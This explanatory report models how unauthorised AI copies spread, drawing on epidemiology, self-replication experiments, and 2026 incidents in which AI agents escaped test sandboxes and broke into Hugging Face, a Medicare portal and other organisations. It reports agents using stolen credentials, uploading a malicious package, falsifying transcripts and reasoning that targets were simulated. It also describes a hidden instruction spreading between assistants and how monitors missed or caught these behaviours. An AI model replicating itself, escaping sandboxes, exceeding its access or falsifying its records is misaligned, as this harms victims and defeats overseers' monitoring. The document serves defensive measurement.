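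Researchers use weight fingerprints, which are statistical signatures, to work out which existing model a given model derives from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, have no documented parentage. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, compares them with a database of known models, and returns either a calibrated probability or no verdict. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses weights to distinguish models of independent origin from models in the same series or with a shared base. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that runs each model 250 times and works even when two models have no weights in common.

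These methods identify a copy's model family, but a provider needs to know which running copy started another. If ten governed copies and a thousand niche copies all run the same open-weight model, their fingerprints are identical. A mismatch is more informative, because a new copy is more likely to be an import if no governed copy was running its model. If copies retrained themselves slightly before each round of copying, the changes would build up along each line of descent, as mutations do in a virus, and investigators might reconstruct a family tree. They would still need to know how often a match is wrong. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most existing methods rely on rules of thumb without rigorous statistical guarantees.

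Records also expire, which can leave cases unclassified. *Mapping residual transmission for malaria elimination* reports that Swaziland confirmed 2,129 malaria cases between 2010 and June 2014. It investigated 1,524 of them and classified 870 of those, or 57 per cent, as imported, so the simple estimate of R is 0.43. Cauchemez and colleagues recommend calculating bounds when the missing cases may differ from the rest. If all 605 uninvestigated cases were local, R would be 0.59; if all were imported, it would be 0.31. Both bounds are below one, so the missing records don't change the main conclusion.

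Swaziland also changed its rules. Health workers first asked patients about travel in the previous two weeks, then four weeks from August 2012, and later eight, according to *Mapping residual transmission for malaria elimination*. A longer window classifies more cases as imported even if nothing else changes, so the first extension may account for part of the rise to two thirds in 2012. A cloud provider that started keeping its launch logs for 90 days instead of 30 would have the same problem.

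How a provider classifies copies of unknown origin can determine whether it appears to have local replication under control. If it counts every copy as local unless it can trace an outside parent, poor records make its control look worse than it is. In an extreme case, *Using observed incidence to calibrate the transmission level of a mathematical model* reports estimates of malaria's reproduction number that exceed one "by construction" wherever health authorities recorded no imports. If the provider instead counts every copy of unknown origin as an import, it can blame outside sources for copies that its own machines produced.

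### An example with wrong labels

Suppose investigators mistake 30 per cent of imports for local copies, because niche copies often use stolen keys that belong to accounts on the platform. They also mistake 10 per cent of local copies for imports. Of the 343 new copies in the earlier example, 143 are local and 200 are imports.

| | Truly local | Truly imported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled local | 129 | 60 | 189 |
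| Labelled imported | 14 | 140 | 154 |
| Total | 143 | 200 | 343 |

The provider divides 189 by the previous generation's 286 copies and gets 0.66, although the true local number is 0.5. Li and colleagues give the general formula. If a is the share of imports that investigators label local, and b is the share of local copies that they label imported, then

estimated R / true R = 1 − b + a × (imports / local copies).

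Here the ratio is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 × 200/143, or 1.32. The two errors cancel only when b/a equals the ratio of imports to local copies, which is 1.4 in the example. If the error rates were 10 per cent for imports and 40 per cent for local copies, the estimate would be 0.37, and local control would look better than it is.

Mislabelled imports distort the estimate most on well-run platforms, where there are few local copies to outweigh them. If the provider reduced its true local number to 0.1 and the type shares settled again, the niche would have about 182 governed copies for every 10,000. The next generation would contain 18 local copies and 200 imports. With the original error rates, investigators would label 76 copies local, and the estimate would be 0.42. The provider would have cut local copying by four fifths, but its estimate would fall by only about a third.

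If the error rates are known, an analyst can reverse the calculation:

true local copies = [(1 − a) × labelled local − a × labelled imported] / (1 − a − b).

For the table, this is (0.7 × 189 − 0.3 × 154)/0.6, which gives the 143 local copies, apart from rounding. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the random error in the counts. Li and colleagues estimate the error rates from contact-tracing surveys. A cloud provider could measure them by planting harmless test copies, some from outside and some made from test copies already on its machines, and checking how investigators label each one.

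Even when copies are correctly labelled as imported or local, their average replication number can mislead if the two groups multiply at different rates. Creswell, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examine how such differences affect estimates for infectious diseases in *Heterogeneity in the onwards transmission risk between local and imported cases*. Suppose a platform scrutinizes new accounts closely, so imports leave only 0.2 local successors on average, while local successors start inside trusted accounts and leave 1.1. If the niche grows by a fifth per generation and imports grow with it, the platform settles at two local successors for every import, and the average across both groups is 0.8. The provider would conclude that the copies on its platform would die out if imports stopped, when the local lines would in fact keep growing.

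### Copies that move between providers

Whether a copy is an import also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. *The use of spatial and genetic tools to assess Plasmodium falciparum transmission* estimates a reproduction number for the Zambian city of Lusaka, treating patients who had recently travelled outside the district as possible imports. An infection caught elsewhere in Zambia is imported for Lusaka but local for the country. Similarly, a copy that moves from one governed cloud to another is an import for the second provider but local for the governed sector.

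Suppose two governed clouds each hold a steady 100 copies. Each copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors in its own cloud and 0.4 in the other, and the ungoverned niche sends ten copies to each cloud per generation. Each provider then counts 50 local successors and 50 imports, 40 of them from the other cloud, and reports a local reproduction number of 0.5. Across both clouds, 180 of the 200 copies have parents in one of the two clouds, so the joint reproduction number is 0.9, close to the threshold of 1.

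A regulator who added up the two providers' imports would get 100 per generation, although only 20 came from the niche. If the regulator then used a known spillover rate to estimate the niche's size, the estimate would be five times too high. The regulator would also underestimate the joint local number. If each copy left 0.6 successors in the other cloud instead of 0.4, the joint number would be 1.1, and copies would multiply across the two clouds even without imports from the niche, while both providers still reported 0.5.

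A copy that moves may also appear twice in the sector's total, once in each provider's records. It has also already been running for some time when it arrives. Roberts and Nishiura (2011), in *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases*, found that an earlier study of the 2009 influenza pandemic in New Zealand had overestimated the reproduction number, partly because it ignored how long imported cases had already been infected. A copy that ran mostly in one cloud may likewise have started most of its successors there before it moved to another.

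To tell where imported copies came from, providers would have to compare records. Each could list its imports with the time, the launching address and coded versions of the account and payment details, so that other providers could search for matches without seeing its customers' data. They could then divide imports into those from another governed cloud, those from outside the governed sector and those of unknown origin. Only imports from outside the governed sector belong in a series meant to track the ungoverned niche. Adding those of unknown origin would give an upper bound.

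## Laboratory experiments: what AI systems have done when asked to replicate

The copying rates in the examples so far were invented, and laboratory experiments can replace only some of them with measurements. In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model, a population grows if κq exceeds μ, where q is the chance that a copy's attempt to spread succeeds, κ is the average number of copies that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of copies lost per interval. Several groups have measured q or something close to it, and some have timed the interval, but their experiments leave μ unknown.

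### Success per attempt

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran the earliest tests, which involved no break-in. They instructed two openly available models to clone themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one model produced a working replica in 50 per cent of ten trials and the other in 90 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate for the first model could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

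RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, split replication into tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up the model on new computers and persisting there. It tested these tasks separately, never as one sequence. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten tries was enough. This scoring is generous for estimating q, because a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent tries has an even chance of at least one success in ten. At that rate, a run of four steps, one from each area and without retries, would succeed about once in 42,000 attempts.

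Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested hacking and replication together in more than 1,000 runs. A model had to break into a server with one planted weakness, install a complete AI model there and get it to answer queries. The table gives results for the first server in the series.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
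|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they quote, which is reasonable for a measure of ability. But a copy that refuses leaves no successor, so the last column is closer to q.

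The rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months, from the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and is far too large to be due to chance. But neither figure is a rate of self-replication, because the Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not transfer their own weights. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters. If Opus 4.6 started a chain of copies, the Qwen copies would continue it at Qwen's much lower rate.

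In the runs it did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server 64 per cent of the time but produced a working replica only 19 per cent of the time. The largest drop in success came when the model handed the installation to a second agent. Air and colleagues had not tuned the software around the model for the task, and they expect better software would raise the success rate. If so, q could rise without any improvement in the models.

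### Copies of copies

AI copies can keep multiplying only if new copies can also replicate. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a server after a successful installation and starting a new attack from it. Excluding runs it refused, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Later targets may have been harder, because the planted weakness changed from step to step, so the decline does not establish that replication weakens with each generation. The model refused no runs at the second step and 78 per cent at the third, where it produced six working replicas in 421 runs.

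In a separate run without saved states, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and the model passed it on with each copy. Three rounds took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. At this model's one-in-three success rate in the main tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. A single completed chain is therefore poor evidence of how often chains would last.

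Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and each copy could make several more. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses planted on them. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained high-level control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

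The population grew from one copy to about 21, doubling every 1.6 days on average. It probably grew faster at first, before the supply of vulnerable machines ran down. These averages can't give a reproduction number for an open network. About 21 copies made about 20 new ones, or 0.95 each, and any family tree that stops growing gives a figure just below one, however fast it grew. Guan and colleagues publish the trees of individual runs, which are more informative because an analyst could count how many new copies each copy made. Variation in that number strongly affects the chance that a new line dies out.

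### What the host has to supply

Guan and colleagues' worm took control of 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into, a much higher rate than Qwen3.5-122B achieved in the Palisade tests. But the task was easier on many of those machines, because only hosts with GPUs had to run the AI model. Weaker devices ran the program around it and sent their queries to an infected GPU host, so a count of infected machines overstates the number of copies that could survive alone.

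This dependence could change the result of the two-platform example, in which enforcement on governed platforms barely affected growth in the niche. If the weaker devices are in the niche but the GPU hosts they rely on are mostly in well-run clouds, removing a host would cut off a group of devices outside the cloud. Enforcement in the clouds could then slow the whole population. A worm whose model runs on the weaker devices themselves would not be slowed this way.

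In experiments in October 2026, Anthropic examined how close such a worm is. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, a replication job needing 100,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, would take about three days without delays or mistakes. Each new copy would also need another 15 boxes.

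Cheap devices could still run a large population of AI copies. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's researchers calculated that the two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet at its peak could run about 133,000 copies, with 15 devices per copy. That is a rough estimate of the capacity K at which a niche fills up, provided that the devices in each group can communicate quickly enough.

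Another of Anthropic's tests measured how well a model could install another model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, had to install Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on nine kinds of machine, from a small hobbyist board to data-centre processors. It succeeded on eight. Installation is one step of replication, and Qwen3.5-9B was installing a different model rather than itself.

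GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, completed a longer sequence. Anthropic set up eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud, each with an entry point that required no authentication. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. It too installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, while GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. If that server had stopped, the spread would have stopped too, unless the small models could continue it. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models in the test finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing them.

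Zhou and Freeman's expected doubling time of days is therefore a forecast for a kind of replicator that nobody has yet run from start to finish. They also forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Qwen3.6-27B, which is already below that size, replicated in about a quarter of Palisade's runs, although it had a data-centre GPU to run on. The findings are compatible, since the tests differed and a quarter is far from reliable, but they suggest that the remaining gap is in consistency.

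### Lines that improve

Copies of the same model can have different chances of success. Anthropic let successive instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes that earlier instances had written about installing a model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation.

An improvement that large could turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Suppose that in each interval every copy makes one attempt, each success adds one copy, and half of all copies disappear. At a success rate of 45 per cent the population shrinks by 5 per cent per interval, and at 84 per cent it grows by 34 per cent. An observer who measured only the first generations would expect the population to die out. It might, but a line that survived long enough would start to grow rapidly. The calculation uses Anthropic's rates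 only as an illustration, because they cover installation but not finding a machine or breaking into it.

If lines improve, the two-platform model's assumption that every copy of a type has the same average number of successors would also fail. Lines on governed platforms tend to end early, so the best notes would accumulate in the niche. Imports could then arrive better equipped than the copies already in the cloud, and a provider that estimated local replication from older cases would underestimate it for new ones.

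### Instructions that spread without copying a model

A hidden instruction can also spread between AI systems without any weights being copied. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal AI assistants that keep private memories and never contact one another. An assistant reads a document containing a hidden instruction, remembers the instruction and reproduces it in a document that its user later passes on. In the larger simulations, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight handovers. The main experiments assume that an assistant can send documents to an outside service that the attacker controls.

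These infections are not copies in Crawley and Tanaka's sense, because each assistant was already running with its user's approval. A provider that counted only unauthorised instances would find none, no matter how far the instruction had spread.

The simulations offer some evidence on how many opportunities an instruction has to spread, which the hacking tests leave out. Over a whole simulation, an assistant receives an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. Each document received is also one that another assistant sent, so the average assistant can infect at most 1.2 or 4.6 others. For each infected assistant to infect one other on average, at least 83 per cent of handovers would have to pass on the instruction in the quietest settings, but only 22 per cent in the busiest. The same instruction could therefore die out in one office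 and spread widely in another, even if the assistants were equally easy to infect. An assistant that writes for the whole office could also infect far more others than the average assistant.

### Soft targets and interested parties

Jamieson O'Reilly objected that a company would notice an intruder moving 100 gigabytes to every new host. This applies to the Palisade tests because the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues largely accept his other objection, about weak defences. Their servers lacked the protective layers of a real deployment and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely expose them. The instruction also named the target. The researchers expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding reachable servers with suitable GPUs and weaknesses that current models can exploit.

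On noise, they reply that large transfers of model weights are routine wherever people work with AI. In some successful runs, the agent also chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine. A monitor would then see an ordinary download from a popular website.

Small models would weaken O'Reilly's objection further if they could complete the sequence, which they have yet to do. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, an eight-billion-parameter model is about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. In Anthropic's tests, the models that fitted on cheap devices failed to complete the sequence, and the one that completed it was more than a terabyte in size. The disagreement is now mostly about how soon a model that fits on a cheap device will be able to complete it.

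Guan and colleagues partly answer the complaint about soft targets. Their network mixed servers, office computers and household devices, and the worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. But the researchers planted every weakness. They also deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a watchful company might have caught it early, whereas a criminal would presumably add one. The results are therefore a poor guide to how long such a worm would survive under monitoring.

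Some critics distrust Anthropic. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* dismisses the company's claims about an earlier model, Claude Mythos, as "fearmongering-as-hype". Anthropic sells AI models and may gain when people believe they are powerful, so its forecast for the end of 2026 should be treated with caution. That motive is a weaker reason to doubt the test counts, which include plenty of failures, and it doesn't apply to the Toronto and Cambridge researchers behind the worm. Palisade's results are the easiest for outsiders to check, because it has published its code and the records of its runs. Guan and colleagues keep the worm's code private for safety and plan to give access only to vetted researchers.

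### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number is the rate at which copies are removed. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy lasts that long, Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts, would need about four attempts on average to replace itself, or a suitable target every 2.7 days. Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 7 per cent, would need about 14 attempts, or a target every 17 hours. We don't know whether suitable targets would turn up that often, because Palisade's researchers supplied them. On a governed platform that removed copies within a day, even Qwen3.6-27B would need a new target every six and a half hours.

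No experiment followed copies from weakly monitored machines to governed ones or back. Palisade's chain crossed between commercial cloud providers, but the researchers had rented all the machines, so the providers had no unauthorised customer to find. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres. The spillover rate is therefore still a guess, and without it a cloud provider can't use its own count of copies to estimate how many are in the niche.

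It is equally uncertain whether copies can survive for long. The worm ran for a week at a time and Palisade's chain for less than three hours. Copies in a niche that grows by a fifth every three days would take about five weeks to multiply tenfold, and would have to survive every power cut and software update in that time.

All these tests also measured what models do when told to replicate. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw success on its replication tests rise from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts. The lack of reported spontaneous attempts matters less if a person launches the first copy, because every copy can be given the same instruction, as happened in Palisade's chain.

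| Quantity in the models | Best measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt (q) | 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, refusals included (Air and colleagues) | One planted weakness, and a named target |
| Time per generation, data-centre hardware | About 54 minutes (Air and colleagues) | One chain of three copies |
| Time per generation, household devices | None | Zhou and Freeman forecast a doubling time of days |
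| Uneven numbers of successors | Family trees from 15 runs (Guan and colleagues) | 33 machines, planted weaknesses |
| Change in success along a line | 45% to 84% over five generations (Digital Trends) | Installation step only |
| Dependence on the host | Installation on eight of nine hardware types (Tom's Hardware) | The model installed a different model |
| Gain from collaboration (β) | 0.025 to 0.069 (Crawley and Tanaka) | Fitted to a hacking test without replication |
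| Suitable targets found per generation | None | |
| Average successors within the niche | None | |
| Average successors within governed platforms | None | |
| Spillover from the niche to governed platforms | None | |
| Flow from governed platforms to the niche | None | |
| Removal rate (μ) | None | |
| Share of copies that investigators find | None | |
| Capacity of the niche (K) | None | Anthropic's figure of 133,000 copies is a calculation |

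## Incident reports: who noticed unauthorised AI activity in 2026, and when

As far as the published accounts show, none of the break-ins by AI agents that came to light in 2026 involved a self-sustaining population of copies. Developers had started the agents, mostly for tests, and unlike the models in the replication experiments, these agents were not instructed to copy themselves. The incidents are still useful evidence about monitoring because they show how long companies with detailed logs took to find out what their systems had done on other people's computers.

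### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in isolated sandboxes and were supposed to have no internet access, but they shared a server from which they could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents used flaws in this server to get online. They then found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and used them to attack the site, where they expected to find material related to their tasks. They ran their first commands on a Hugging Face machine on 11 July, and went from that machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

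Hugging Face noticed the attack within five days. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise, flagged the attack, and the company announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model the agents ran on.

OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, partly by luck. The day before, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure had set off an alarm. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies then found that the same outside account appeared in both investigations, and that Hugging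 Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's software server. Neither company could have made the link from its own records alone.

OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the shared server and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the server, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still did not understand why the message board mattered.

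Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, since the July agents found a new flaw in the rebuilt server. But OpenAI had observed the relevant behaviour eight weeks before it discovered the consequences, so its delay was mainly in interpreting the evidence.

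### How investigators reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face worked from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial AI models refused to analyse it because it contained real attack commands, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It later recovered about 17,600 actions by combining its platform logs with logs from a sandbox the agents had used, according to the timeline in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

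OpenAI gave outside investigators a different set of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The number on the board rose because OpenAI launched more batches of agents, without any local copying.

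Some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, though it may be describing different runs. METR also had so much material that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

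METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response to the incident, so METR did not check what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Hugging Face's announcement confirms that the victim noticed first, but the account of the earlier warnings comes only from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

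### Three months in Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional company to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, whose test environment was used, had noticed.

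The break-ins affected three real organisations. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything. In one incident, Claude also published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before PyPI's security software removed it automatically. The removal did not reveal that an AI model had uploaded the package, or that the same model was using stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

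Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent overlooked some in which Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic found the break-in in August while preparing transcripts for an investigation by METR. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

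Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is complete. If the search had a 50 per cent chance of missing any given incident, it would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about those four when it ran the search, so any undiscovered incidents might be harder to find.

Transcripts can mislead the people and programs that read them. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, the software missed the PyPI incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen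 caught such behaviour reliably. They would have had time to act, since the runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was outdated, and that OpenAI found the break-in during a review it had started after the Hugging Face attack. The agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

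OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the government 30 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notification to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, then took until 15 September to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra as well.

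Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI's review of its models' activity brought the case to light. Much less is public about the records in this case than in the other two, and TechRadar reports that the exact method of entry is still unknown.

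### What the delays would mean for a growing population

The table shows how long after each break-in the developer discovered it. The last column shows how much a hypothetical population would grow in that time if it increased by a fifth every three days, as in the earlier two-platform example.

| Incident | Activity | First to notice the break-in | Developer learned | Delay | Hypothetical growth |
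|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days | 1.7-fold |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 11 August | 54 days | 27-fold |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | At least 170-fold |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic | August | Six to eight months | At least 60,000-fold, if enough machines were available |

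Intrusions in May involving Google's Gemini models were confirmed only in September, but that date does not show when Google itself learned of them.

A growing population of AI copies might be noticed sooner than a single break-in, because more victims would have a chance to notice. Records show whether four of the victims detected the break-in themselves, and only Hugging Face did. If every victim independently had a one-in-four chance of noticing, ten break-ins would all go unnoticed 6 per cent of the time. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The chance might be closer to one in a hundred on neglected machines, in which case a hundred break-ins would all go unnoticed 37 per cent of the time.

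In these cases, developers could also go back months later and read what the agents had done, because the agents ran in tests the developers had set up. A copy in the niche, such as one running its own weights on a hijacked television box, would send no transcript to its developer. Investigators would have only the records of the machines it used or attacked, and those machines may keep none.

### One detection behind three discoveries

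The discoveries were not independent. Hugging Face's detection helped OpenAI recognise its own role, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search for similar cases. The same attack prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. If investigators counted only the first detection in each cluster, as Cauchemez and colleagues did for pig influenza, they would count one detection by a victim for all the incidents in the table.

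The activity in these incidents was spread from January to July, but the incidents became public in a burst from July onwards. The burst reflects how hard companies were looking, although a real increase could also have taken place. Anyone who plotted the incidents only by the date they became public might conclude that AI agents had suddenly become more dangerous.

These disclosures cannot show how often undisclosed activity occurs, because they come from a few companies that kept records, searched them and published what they found. Every incident in the table also arose in a test or internal evaluation, often without the safeguards that developers put on their released products. There are other known cases. ITPro reports that OpenAI revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour in September, and Anthropic mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported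 while testing Claude Mythos 5.

Even within one company's records, the rate of break-ins depends almost entirely on what investigators count. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. There were seven such runs among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, or about one in 69 million. The first set consisted of cybersecurity tests, while the second included many transcripts in which nobody had asked Claude to attack anything. Neither rate would apply to copies that a criminal had launched.

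In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation agency's disruption to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI activity. Counting such rumours would overstate the number of incidents, but counting only confirmed cases would miss any that nobody had investigated.

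## Network measurements: botnets and abusive hosting

Botnets are the closest observed case of software populations that grow on machines nobody looks after. They consist of ordinary computers, routers and television boxes whose owners rarely notice the bot software, so researchers have had to count them from outside. More than twenty years of these counts show which kinds of growth outsiders notice and how much a count can differ from the true population size.

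### Telescopes, sinkholes and honeypots

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive is stray, and much of it comes from infected machines trying random addresses to find new victims. Infected machines also usually contact a control server for orders. A researcher who gains control of that server's domain name can direct those contacts to a sinkhole, a server that receives them so they can be counted. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks easy to break into and records what intruders do, including what they install.

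Large network operators can also search their traffic records. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, investigates patterns such as many Asus routers in different places starting to contact the same server.

Two methods of monitoring the same botnet can detect almost entirely different parts of it. Telekom Security (2026) compared a month of suspicious logins to Microsoft's Entra identity service with a week of Deutsche Telekom's records of traffic to control servers. Each source showed about 150 addresses, but only one customer's address appeared in both. The logins pointed mainly to Zyxel network devices, while the traffic records showed a broader mix.

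### An alarm that looks for growth

Stray traffic surges for many reasons, so an alarm based only on how much of it a network telescope receives will often be false. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed looking for exponential growth instead. While most vulnerable machines are still uninfected, each infected machine infects a roughly constant number α of others per minute. The worm's scans should therefore grow by a steady factor of 1 + α each minute, which harmless surges rarely do.

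Their system starts looking for growth once scans exceed twice their usual level for three intervals in a row. It then estimates α with a Kalman filter, which revises the estimate with each new observation. The system reports a worm if the estimate settles near a positive value, and treats the surge as noise if the estimate settles near zero or keeps fluctuating.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of Code Red, a worm that infected about 360,000 machines in July 2001, using a telescope of about a million addresses. The simulation began with ten infected machines, and the filter switched on after 128 minutes. Its estimate had settled by minutes 199 to 223, when the worm had infected 1 to 2 per cent of the vulnerable machines. In a simulation of Slammer, a much faster worm from 2003, the estimate settled after 45 seconds, when about 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines were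 infected.

In the Code Red simulation, an alarm at one or two per cent comes after 3,600 to 7,200 machines are infected, several hundred times the initial ten. The method is also slower than a simple threshold. About 340 infected machines double the telescope's usual traffic, and the filter took more than an hour after switching on to recognise the growth. However, most surges of noise won't set off its alarm. The noise in these simulations may have been too mild, though. It came from one network's records of Code Red, and the researchers had no such records for Slammer.

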